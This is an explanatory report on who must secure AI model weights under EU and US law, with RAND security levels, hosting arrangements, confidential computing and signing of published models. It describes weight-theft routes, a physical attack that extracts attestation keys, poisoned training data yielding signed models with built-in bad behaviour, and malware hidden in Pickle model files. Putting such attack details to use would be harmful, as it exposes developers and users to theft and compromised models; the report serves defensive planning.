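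Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory decides which attackers it must be able to resist, including at least non-state outsiders and insiders. It also encrypts the model's weights, limits access to them and keeps a register of every device and location that stores them. The register would have to include the machines of any company that hosts the model.

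Under the code, a signatory can leave a model out of the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption reflects RAND's point about comparable capabilities, and it will cover more closed models as published ones improve. The commitment also ends when the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The comparison won't always be easy, because a model can be worse than a published one at most tasks but better at a single dangerous one. The exemption also doesn't appear in Article 55, so a provider that hasn't signed the code would have to argue that little protection is adequate for a model the code would exempt, which seems a good argument.

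The three states have nothing equivalent. Suppose a developer has a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a rival publishes a better model. If the developer has signed the code, it can stop applying the code's weight protections to its model, but in California it still has to cover those weights in its framework.

Hosting or distributing a model does not by itself make a company its provider under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a developer that uploads a model to an online repository run by another company. The developer is the provider. Offering a model through a cloud service also places it on the market, but the company that developed it is normally still the provider. The guidelines do not bind the courts, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

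The provider's duty extends to the model's physical infrastructure. If a cloud platform owns the building and the machines, the provider can protect them only by getting the platform to do it.

### When changing a model makes a company its provider

A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of the result. The European Commission thinks this should happen only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses computing power as an indicator, so the modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

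To apply the test, a company needs two estimates. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. Say the hospital from the earlier examples downloaded a model with 70 billion weights that the developer had trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Threshold for the modifier: one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴.
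- The hospital's fine-tuning on 500 million tokens of clinical notes: 6 × 70 billion × 500 million = 2.1 × 10²⁰.

The hospital has used one ten-thousandth of the computing power that would make it a provider. The number of weights appears in both estimates and cancels out, so for a company that retrains the whole model, the test depends on how much text it uses compared with the developer. To become a provider, the hospital would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens of notes, a third of what the developer used.

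Developers don't always disclose how much computing power they used. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other.

| Original model | Threshold if the modifier knows the original figure | Threshold if it cannot know or estimate it |
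|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, no systemic risk | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 6 × 10²⁵ operations, systemic risk | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The hospital is still well below even the lowest of these figures. But a specialist firm that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the second model would be a provider only if it didn't know the original figure. Any firm planning a large modification should therefore ask the developer for that figure in writing.

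If the original model had no systemic risk, the modifier mostly has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original did have systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties, including Article 55's cybersecurity duty. If the modifier keeps the new weights private, it has to protect them much as the original developer would have to protect its own.

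Control of the weights matters directly in one place in the guidelines, where a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. It may then be unclear whether the customer or the original provider has modified the model, and according to a footnote, control over the weights may be an important factor. A customer that uploads data to a developer's service and never controls the altered weights therefore has a good argument that it isn't the modifier.

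The Commission says that few modifications currently reach the threshold and that the test is mainly for the future. A company that only compresses a published model, or fine-tunes it on its own records, is unlikely to reach the threshold.

### A provider that never trained anything

The guidelines also describe how a company can become a provider without training or modifying a model. If a developer clearly and unequivocally excludes its model from the EU market, but another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the European Commission considers the second company the model's provider.

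If the model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties in Article 55. This makes some sense for a company that has its own copy of the model. But the same reasoning applies to a company that builds its product on an API. That company would owe adequate cybersecurity for a model on machines it doesn't own or control, run by a developer that never wanted European customers.

This is the clearest legal example of a weight security duty that suits the company poorly. The company can easily avoid it by checking the developer's terms for a territorial exclusion before building a product for Europe, and choosing another model if it finds one.

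### General security law reaches hosts directly

Besides the AI-specific laws above, hosts and deployers must follow older, broader laws that seldom mention models. In Europe, some of these are stricter for hosts than anything in the AI Act.

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main network-security law, covers medium-sized and large companies in important sectors, including cloud computing, data centres and health care. These companies must manage risks to the security of their systems, which the directive defines to include the confidentiality and integrity of stored data. A developer's weight file on a cloud platform is stored data, so the platform has a legal duty to protect closed weights, even though the directive does not mention model weights.

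NIS2 also requires an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For cloud providers, a 2024 Commission regulation defines "significant" to include a suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of data connected with the service. The theft of a customer's closed weights would appear to qualify, even if no one was injured. A European host would thus have to report a theft that caused no injuries, which California would not require even the developer to report.

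The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks since January 2025 and largely replaces their NIS2 duties. It treats a company that sells AI to a bank through an API as a technology supplier. The bank remains responsible for its own compliance, and its contract with the supplier must cover data confidentiality and integrity. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. In November 2025 they designated the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. This gives supervisors oversight of some of the companies most likely to host model weights, although DORA was not written with weights in mind.

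Article 15 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people for credit. Once the high-risk rules take effect, the provider of such a system must make it resistant to attacks, including attempts to tamper with its training data or with a pre-trained model inside it. The duty is largely to protect the system's integrity, and it can apply to a company whose model is entirely public. A company that only uses a high-risk system has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system's performance.

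Trade-secret law indirectly affects companies that host model weights, by giving developers a strong reason to impose security terms on them. In both the United States and the EU, information is a trade secret only if it has value because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights can qualify only if they are unpublished, and a developer that hands them over without security terms may find it hard to prove that it took reasonable steps. The law gives the owner a claim against a thief, but it does not require a host to secure the weights, and a host whose copy is stolen has not ordinarily misappropriated it.

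Breach-notification laws mainly cover personal data. Under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, an organisation has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach that puts people at risk, and a supplier that processes data for the organisation must tell it about a breach without undue delay. US states have their own versions. These laws apply to weights only if someone could extract personal data from them. The European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators should judge each case separately. The hospital with a model trained on patient notes therefore has to consider whether someone could extract patient data from its weights. If an intruder had taken only custom weights from Fireworks, and those weights contained no personal data, these laws would probably not have required notice.

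### Federal measures in the United States

The federal government has twice tried to regulate weight security directly. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to report who owned and possessed the weights and how the weights were protected. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry. Unlike the state laws, it distinguished owning weights from possessing them, but only developers had to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

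The second attempt was an export control, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Published weights needed no licence, and the department also meant to exempt closed models weaker than the best published one. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

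The withdrawn rule would have bound hosts, because export controls apply to whoever sends a controlled item abroad. A cloud platform that copied a developer's closed weights to a foreign data centre could have needed a licence, even if it had trained nothing. A model-sharing site would have had few obligations, since its public files were exempt. A rule of this kind still applies to a file after it passes to another company, as a security duty for hosts would have to. The government can reinstate such controls by regulation, without a new act of Congress, so a host should check the current control list before it moves closed weights across a border.

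Contracts sometimes require a supplier to comply with an executive order, such as Executive Order 14409. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. It binds a private company only where it rests on a power Congress has given the president, or where an agency turns it into a regulation or a contract term. A host that receives such a clause should ask which regulation or term applies to it, because it can't work out its obligations from the order's number.

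### The four firms under these laws

The four example firms in the table are assumed to operate in both the United States and the EU, to be large enough for NIS2 to apply, and to have never trained a frontier model.

| Law | Bank calling a closed model by API | Cloud platform hosting a closed model | Model-sharing site | Hospital with a fine-tuned published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No weight duty | None directly; the developer may pass duties on by contract | No weight duty | None, with a small doubt in Illinois if the original model exceeded 10²⁶ operations |
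| AI Act, Article 55 | None, unless the developer excluded the EU and the bank built the model into its own product | None directly; the provider must see that the infrastructure is secure | None; the developer that uploads a model is its provider | None; its fine-tuning is far below one third |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not for ordinary customer service | Only through contracts with providers of high-risk systems | Usually none | Possibly, if the system counts as a high-risk medical device and the hospital is its provider |
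| NIS2 | DORA mostly applies instead | Yes, including the weights as stored data | Probably, if it counts as a cloud service | Yes, for its systems generally |
| DORA | Yes, including its contract with the AI supplier | Through contracts with banks, and directly if designated critical | Only as a supplier to financial firms | No |
| Trade-secret law | Nothing to protect in the weights | Protects the developer, which will want security terms | Protects the owners of private files | Protects the altered weights if the hospital keeps them secret |
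| Breach-notification law | If personal data leaks | If personal data leaks | If personal data leaks | Yes for patient records, and possibly for the weights |

No AI-specific law in the table directly requires the cloud platform to protect weights. AI law places that duty on developers, and hosts take it on mainly through contracts. Other laws can still bind the platform directly, at least in Europe, where NIS2 applies to it regardless of its contract.

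Two exceptions cover companies other than the original developer, and both come from the European Commission's guidelines. The first is a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power originally used to train it, which is close to being a developer. The second is a company that brings into the EU a model that its developer had excluded from the EU market. The withdrawn export rule would have been a third exception, and the most important one for hosts. The American penalties on "any person" are probably not an exception, and even if they are, they concern filings.

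The remaining obligations come from contracts, and the state laws give developers a good reason to write them. A large frontier developer risks a penalty for breaking its own framework if the framework describes protections for its weights and the developer stores the weights with a host that doesn't provide those protections. New York also preserves the developer's right to argue that another person or company was responsible for the harm from an incident. The developer could therefore blame a host in court even if the host had never filed anything with the state, and the security measures the host had agreed to would matter a good deal.

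## Securing closed weights hosted for another company

A company that stores a developer's closed frontier weights needs about the same security as the developer, since a thief will try whichever of the two has weaker defences. RAND accepts this reasoning, and its measures against organised criminals and insiders include a supply chain whose security matches the organisation's own.

The law mostly leaves hosts' duties to contracts, so the host and the company that owns the weights have to settle the details themselves, including who can access the weights and how capable an attacker they want to keep out.

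### Who can reach the weights

Cloud platforms are the most familiar hosts. Amazon sells access to other developers' closed models through Bedrock, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's through Azure. According to its Bedrock documentation, Amazon copies each developer's model into accounts that Amazon staff own and operate, and the developers cannot enter these accounts. Microsoft tells customers that it runs OpenAI's models inside Azure, separately from the services OpenAI runs itself.

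The two companies say this mainly to reassure customers that a developer won't see their prompts. It is less reassuring for the developer, which can't watch over its own weights and has to trust the platform to do so.

A developer can also run the model itself on rented machines. CoreWeave, which rents out AI hardware, writes in a press release that cloud customers have typically had to trust the provider. The provider may administer the encryption keys, have privileged access to the servers and manage the environment where the software runs. Its engineers may then be able to copy the model even though the developer operates it.

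Other customers want the model on machines they own, often because their data must not leave a building or a country. Google offers its closed Gemini models this way through Google Distributed Cloud. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, customers are asking AI labs for increasingly valuable frontier models on infrastructure they control. The customer's administrators then have physical access to the machines, and the developer may have only a contract to protect the weights. The weights can then leak, as Mistral's did, apparently through an early-access customer.

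Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, is an unusually well-documented example. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer on its classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI had said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft on the project and that researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the machine. An OpenAI representative brought the weights to Los Alamos in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with an armed escort, according to Keating's (2026) Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which van der Weij quotes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

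Carrying the files by hand kept them off public networks, and the classified network should keep most outside attackers away from them now. But the weights are on a machine that OpenAI doesn't own. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the US government. Triad is not known for training frontier models, yet it seems to be the host. The laboratory did not say in its announcement who holds the decryption keys or administrator rights, so outsiders can't tell whether Triad's staff could copy the weights.

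| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Who could probably reach decrypted weights, without special hardware protection |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud platform sells access to the model | The platform | The platform's administrators, but often not the developer |
| The developer rents machines from a cloud company | The cloud company runs the hardware and the developer runs the model | Administrators at both companies |
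| The model runs on a customer's premises | The customer | The customer's administrators and anyone who can tamper with the machines |
| The model runs at a government site such as Los Alamos | The site's operator | The operator's administrators, and perhaps the developer's staff |

### Controls for a hosted copy

The 2024 joint guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies describes most of the controls a host needs, and a public cloud platform can use them too.

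A host first has to know where its copies of the weights are. The agencies come closest to asking for an inventory when they recommend version control for models and parameters, so that the organisation can track every change. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as one way thieves get at weights, and regards gathering all copies on a few monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other protections.

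Hosting a model easily produces extra copies of its weights. A platform may keep one in every region where it sells the model, others in its backups, and a compressed version for cheaper hardware. An engineer investigating a crash may save the contents of a server's memory, including the decrypted weights, without thinking of the file as a copy of the model.

The agencies also recommend encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use a key without revealing it. They advise against keeping an archived model and its key in the same place, since one break-in would then expose both.

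If the host controls the module, encryption protects the weights from outsiders but not from the host's most senior administrators. If the developer controls it, the host has to request the key whenever it starts a new server, and the developer can refuse. This protects the weights better, but a fault in the developer's key system could stop the host from serving its customers.

The agencies recommend "aggressively" isolating stored weights, for example in a vault inside a highly restricted zone, which is a separate part of the network with its own controls. They also suggest storing the weights in a hardware security module, but such devices normally hold keys and other small secrets, so a file of several terabytes would have to stay outside. RAND's guide to security controls adds that weights should be kept on secure servers, not on local devices such as laptops. Where feasible, the agencies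 also recommend that organisations disable hardware connections they don't need and guard against attacks that pick up secrets from a machine's electrical or radio emissions.

Few people should have access to the vault, and none should be able to open it alone. The agencies recommend two-person control, in which two authorised people must open the vault together and each can see what the other is doing. One could come from the host's staff and the other from the developer's. Neither company's staff could then copy the weights without the other's knowledge, although an urgent repair at night would need someone from each company. CoreWeave describes a less strict arrangement in which the customer authorises the provider's engineers to access the customer's servers for a particular task, and their access ends when the task is finished.

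Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights. Users need answers, and engineers mostly need to start the model, stop it and measure its performance. The agencies therefore recommend hardening the interfaces to the weights and returning only the data that a task requires. For the most sensitive models, RAND also suggests using hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

A rough calculation shows how much limiting the rate of outgoing data could slow the theft of a model's weights. Suppose a closed model takes up 2.8 terabytes, the same size as Kimi K3, and serves 1,000 users at once. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, the answers total 200,000 bytes a second. If the hardware allowed only that much data out, a thief would need about 162 days to extract the file. Extracting it over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second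 would take about 37 minutes.

A thief could shorten the 162 days by compressing the weights or using several servers. But legitimate traffic is so much smaller than the weight file that a limit should barely affect the host's normal service. The limit would have to apply at the outer boundary, because the servers inside need to load the weights quickly.

The agencies also recommend logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts, and keeping the logs in storage that nobody can alter. An administrator who copied the weights might otherwise erase the evidence. A host can protect itself further by sending the developer a record of each access to the weights as it happens. It should leave customers' prompts out of these records, since the developer doesn't need them to detect a theft.

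When a contract ends or a new version of the model replaces an old one, the host has to delete the weights so that nobody can recover them. The agencies' guidance includes destroying cryptographic keys. This is often the practical method for large files, because destroying the only key makes every encrypted copy useless at once. Decrypted copies, such as the engineer's crash record, remain readable, and the host will find them only if its inventory is accurate.

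Finally, the agencies advise an organisation that runs somebody else's AI system to require a threat model from the developer, describing who might attack the system and how. A host has particular reason to ask for one because the developer has usually tested what the model can do, and so has a better idea of who would want to steal it.

### Choosing a security level

The joint guidance doesn't specify how strong each control must be. A vault may stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system can probably stop. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has everything RAND recommends for SL1 and SL2.

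| Level | What the system can probably stop | Hosted weights it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and wholly untargeted attacks | Closed models that are clearly weaker than published ones |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target | Custom versions of published models, if they contain no very sensitive data |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Closed models at or near the frontier |
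| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Models that could give serious help with weapons or major cyberattacks |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Models whose theft could change the balance of power between states |

The first two columns come from RAND. The third is a judgement about hosts, and reasonable people could rate some of its entries a level higher or lower.

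RAND built the levels by interviewing 32 experts, compiling 38 ways to steal weights and estimating which kinds of attacker could use each one. It generally put a countermeasure in the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it was meant to stop. The experts agreed much more about criminals and insiders than about states, so the measures in SL1 to SL3 have firmer support than those in SL4 and SL5. RAND says the levels are not a complete standard. A contract that required only "SL3" on the basis of the 2024 study would leave the two companies to argue about what it meant.

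For hosts, the most important boundary is between SL2 and SL3. At SL2, the weights stay on servers, the keys are in a management system and the organisation monitors its copies of the weights. However, RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, though it acknowledges that they are among the biggest risks at this level. Every administrator at the host is an insider whom the developer did not hire and can't dismiss. SL2 is therefore a poor choice for another company's valuable weights, even if the host has excellent defences against outsiders.

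RAND's SL3 adds dedicated devices for the weights, approval by several people for sensitive actions, interfaces that make copying difficult, and a programme to detect insider threats. It also includes testing by an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code.

Reaching Security Level 3 is demanding but seems achievable. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, designed for organisations to introduce in stages over six to 12 months. The controls are adapted from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue. Cloud companies that sell to the US government already have to meet many of the catalogue's requirements, so some hosts may have done part of the work. Contract drafters can also cite the new list, which is more definite than the 2024 study.

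SL4 adds isolated storage, specialised hardware for every external interface, hardware limits on output and, where available, confidential computing, which can prevent the host's administrators from reading the weights. Hosts are further from reaching SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. It describes the attackers SL5 is meant to stop as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. A host that claims to meet SL5 today should have to provide very strong evidence.

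Some developers choose security levels differently from the table. Google DeepMind's policy, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), recommends a level in line with RAND's SL2 for models that reach its first threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for those that can fully automate it. A developer might defend SL2 for weights on its own machines if it had separate measures against insiders, but on a host's machines SL2 would not protect the weights from the host's staff, who have the easiest access.

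The right level of security can also fall as models with published weights catch up with closed ones. Los Alamos still needs very strong security for its nuclear research, but the developer of a model similar to o3 might reasonably accept weaker security at an ordinary company than it did in 2025.

### How confidential computing works

On ordinary hardware, encryption protects weights in storage and on the network but not while the model is running. Corvex (2026), which sells hosting for AI models, says in a press release that the main processor on a standard hosted machine decrypts the weights and passes them unencrypted to the graphics processor's memory, where the host's system software may be able to read them. An attacker who takes over that software can do the same.

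Confidential computing is meant to prevent a host from reading the weights it runs. The weights remain encrypted until they are inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the hardware that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. A key service controls the release of the decryption key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* presents confidential computing as a solution for developers who can't trust a host's administrators and for hosts who can't be sure that a developer's software is harmless.

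The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is an open standard for this exchange. Help Net Security describes how it works:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet before it may decrypt them.
2. The host starts the model-serving software in a trusted execution environment. The software asks the key service for a challenge, a value that it can use only once.
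3. The processor, and the graphics processor if the conditions require it, produces an attestation. This ties together the challenge, a measurement of the software that is running and a transport key that belongs to this particular launch.
4. The key service checks the signatures and the certificates behind them, whether anyone has revoked those certificates, and whether the evidence is fresh.
5. If everything matches, the service seals the decryption key so that only that software can open it. If anything differs, the service sends no key.

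Each part of the attestation prevents a different trick. Without the challenge, a host could send old evidence from a machine that had since changed. The measurement exposes software modified to save a copy of the weights. The transport key stops the host from sending evidence from a genuine machine and then reading the reply on a different one. The evidence may also help the host show that it has kept its promises, though it covers only the hardware and software in the exchange.

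The developer can withdraw permission if its conditions change. This stops the service from releasing the key again, but the developer can't retrieve a copy of the weights that someone has already decrypted and taken.

### How far to trust it

OPAQUE sells confidential computing, so its claims need independent confirmation. The company says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and, separately, on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. It also says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. The matching builds are good evidence that others can reproduce the software, but little evidence that it would withstand an attack.

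The public demonstration shows less, because it runs the key service and the model's side of the exchange in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor. As Help Net Security points out, passing the tests confirms that the code's logic works as written. A developer would still have to test the actual machine it planned to put its weights on.

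A more serious problem is that the key service relies on signatures, which don't show whether the signing key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it. OPAQUE itself refers to published research on physical attacks of this kind. In October 2025, academic researchers described one such attack, TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. They recovered secret keys from protected Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the service would send it the decryption key.

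Physical attacks are especially hard to prevent here because the host has the machines. Confidential computing may stop an administrator with only remote access, but a technician who can open a server has more ways to attack it. A developer therefore still needs the host to guard the building, control who enters the server rooms and check the machines for added devices. Corvex says of its product that protection is "no longer a policy choice; it's a certainty", which goes well beyond what the research supports.

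NVIDIA notes that its approach also does not cover vulnerabilities in the application, denial-of-service attacks, or network and storage security outside the protected area. If a flaw in the serving software lets a user run commands inside that area, the hardware will protect the intruder's program along with the model. The hardware does not stop someone from asking the model many questions and training an imitation on the answers.

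A machine on a classified network, such as Venado, could not contact a key service that OpenAI ran on the public internet. The site hosting the machine could run the service itself, but its staff might then be able to change the conditions for releasing the key. The developer could instead supply a sealed device with the key inside. This would help, but the device would stay in a building that the developer doesn't control.

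Confidential computing is still useful because it greatly reduces the number of people who could copy the weights and forces many attackers to be physically present. RAND places it at SL4, on top of all the ordinary measures at the lower levels, which seems about right.

### What developers and cloud companies promise

In December 2025, METR, a research organisation that studies AI risks, counted twelve companies with published policies for managing the most serious risks from their models, and found commitments on weight security in eleven. Most of the passages it collected concern the developer's own models and staff, and only Anthropic's directly addresses weights on a partner's machines.

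Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could not say that a model met its "ASL-3" security standard until it had documented how the model would meet the criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The standard covered attackers including organised criminals, corporate spies and employees, much as RAND's SL3 does. The criteria also included independent tests by expert teams and audits of whether the controls worked.

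The clause placed the duty on Anthropic, but Anthropic could hardly have met it without the host's help. The host would have had to explain its controls, supply evidence and probably let the testers in. Anthropic replaced this version of the policy in February 2026, so a host signing a contract now should work from the current text. The old clause is still a useful template because it sets one standard for the weights wherever they are.

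Other policies have gaps in how they cover hosting. In its policy, Amazon promises extra safeguards when "an Amazon model" reaches a dangerous level of capability. Read literally, that excludes closed models that other developers sell through Bedrock. Amazon also says that the machines customers use to train and run AI models in its cloud use its Nitro system, which it describes as providing confidential computing throughout. Hosted models may well benefit from this, but Amazon designs Nitro, so a developer that relies on it to keep Amazon's staff out must still trust Amazon.

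Microsoft's policy requires protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders for models that the company rates as high-risk, a standard close to SL3. For critical-risk models, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. A developer could ask Microsoft to apply the same measures to hosted weights and write them into the contract, whether or not the policy covers those weights by default.

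Companies that mainly host may have no such policy. CoreWeave, which says it does not compete with its customers as a model provider, is not among the twelve companies METR lists. Instead, it offers technical restrictions on its own access. Customers can keep the keys for stored data in a system they already run, decide when CoreWeave's engineers may enter their servers, and require valid attestation before any secret is released to a workload.

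Some of the protection for weights in use is still planned. CoreWeave says it "intends" to extend NVIDIA's newest confidential computing across its processors and the links between them, beginning with selected machines. The hardware it names, NVIDIA's HGX Rubin NVL8, is due on its cloud in the last quarter of 2026. Until the machines a developer uses have this protection, controlling the storage keys is not enough to keep the weights from a host that can read them in memory. A developer should ask which protections are already running on the machines it will use.

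### Signs that an arrangement is failing

Untracked copies are usually the easiest failure to find. Frontier weights are so large that a host can search its storage for files above a certain size and compare the results with its inventory. If it finds an unlisted copy, the inventory is wrong and any past assurance about deletion is doubtful. A developer should also be suspicious if the host can list its production servers but has to guess about backups, test machines and old versions.

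Keys stored beside the weights are harder to notice because the encrypted files look secure. Both may be in the same backup, or the key may be in a settings file on the server that stores the model. They may also be on separate systems that one administrator account can open. The host can check, for each powerful account, whether someone who stole its password could get both. The Fireworks intruder reached secrets as well as incomplete weights, though those secrets may have been unrelated to decrypting the weights.

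Some duties go undone because each company believes the other is responsible for them. A host may assume that the developer watches for unusual access to the weights, since the developer knows how people normally use the model, while the developer may assume that the host does, since the host has the logs. The NSA and its partners recommend identifying each party's roles and how it will be held accountable for them, particularly where an organisation manages its computers separately from its AI system, as is normal in hosting.

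A flow-down clause, which passes the developer's security duty on to the host, doesn't settle who is responsible for each task if it only repeats the duty in general terms. The companies can check by separately asking staff on each side who reviews the access logs, who can order decryption, who removes a departing engineer's access, and who would call the other company if a theft were discovered at night. If the two sides give different answers, or name departments rather than people, the contract needs more work before the weights arrive.

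## Running or distributing published weights

Keeping a model's weights secret is pointless once anyone can download them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight models, points out that developers can't recall weights they have published. A company that runs an unaltered published model instead has to check the integrity of its copy, and it needs to know where the model came from, which security specialists call provenance. Publication helps with the integrity check because thousands of organisations may have the same file, and any of them can compare its copy with the others.

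Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed using Chinese published models in production, and that these models cost 60 to 90 per cent less to run than American alternatives. Running a model in-house keeps prompts and data away from a provider. But *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, says it also makes the company responsible for access controls, monitoring and vulnerabilities, and that the developer may offer no indemnity.

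### The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on these risks. Microsoft's introduction to it, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), describes a shared taxonomy with evaluations and controls. The taxonomy has five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security) reports that it also lists 30 narrower types of risk. Content, interaction and bias have little to do with who can access or alter a weight file, so a drafter who wants to cover them should do so outside a weight-security clause.

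The two companies' main advice about the files themselves is to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should first use a cryptographic signature to confirm that it has received the file the developer published, and only then test the model, because testing can't establish which model it is. Someone who fine-tunes, compresses or merges a model (combines its weights with another's) can weaken its safeguards without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, so a company that tested only those tasks would not notice the problem.

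Many published models have no signature. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of such a model as an open risk. This is a sensible compromise because companies can still use unsigned models, but somebody has to decide whether to accept each one.

NVIDIA and Microsoft both gain from wide use of published models, since NVIDIA sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out machines. Both signed a July 2026 letter that asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Guidance that puts the work on users suits them better than limits on release would. Still, the advice on provenance is sound whether or not release should be limited, and the companies have since made the taxonomy easier to apply. On 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of testing tools developed with Microsoft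 and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

### Identifying the publisher

A company that wants to run a published model should start at the developer's website and follow the link to the download page, because a search on a model-sharing site may turn up repackaged copies under similar names. Hugging Face alone has more than 2 million models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) warns that people can falsify the documentation there, for example by claiming to have trained a model from scratch when they modified someone else's.

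Cisco's toolkit can catch some of these false claims by testing whether two models share a common origin. It first compares the descriptions of their architecture and, if those are inconclusive, compares their weights. One of its five signals is the pattern of distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each fragment of text inside the model. Every training run produces its own pattern, which survives fine-tuning. A match shows that the models are related, but not whether anyone has planted something harmful in one of them.

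Even when a publisher is honest, its name gives only part of a model's history. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* examines NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. A company with a rule against Chinese models would have to decide whether the rule covers the Qwen-based ones, and it couldn't apply the rule by looking at the publisher's name.

### How signing works

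A publisher that signs its models keeps a private key secret and makes a matching public key available to everyone. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the release and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with its private key.
3. The company that downloads the model gets the public key from a source it trusts and checks the signature.
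4. The company computes the hashes of the files it received and compares them with the manifest.

Changing even one of the 70 billion weights would change the hash, and the comparison would fail. At two bytes per weight, the model is 140 gigabytes. A server that hashes one gigabyte per second would take about two minutes and 20 seconds, so the check is quick enough to repeat every time the company loads the model.

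A hash without a signature is also useful, but only if the company gets it from somewhere an attacker doesn't control. An attacker who replaces a file on a download page can usually replace the hash posted beside it. The attacker would also need the publisher's private key to forge a signature.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these exact files. It doesn't show that the publisher still had sole control of the key, described the model honestly or trained it well. If an attacker poisons the training data and the developer doesn't notice, the developer will sign a model with bad behaviour built in. An old release with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so the company should check that it has a current version.

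### Executable code, isolation and records

After checking the signature, the company should check the model file for executable code. Many publishers have distributed models in Pickle, a Python file format that can run commands when someone opens the file. Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, say attackers have hidden malware in model files and that a scan by the site distributing a file doesn't guarantee the file is safe.

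Safetensors is a safer format than Pickle because it stores only the numbers and a short description of their layout, with no code to execute. If a model comes only in Pickle, the company can convert it on an isolated machine and wipe the machine afterwards. Some models also come with their own program files, which someone should read before allowing them to run. These precautions don't change how the model behaves, since its behaviour comes from the numbers.

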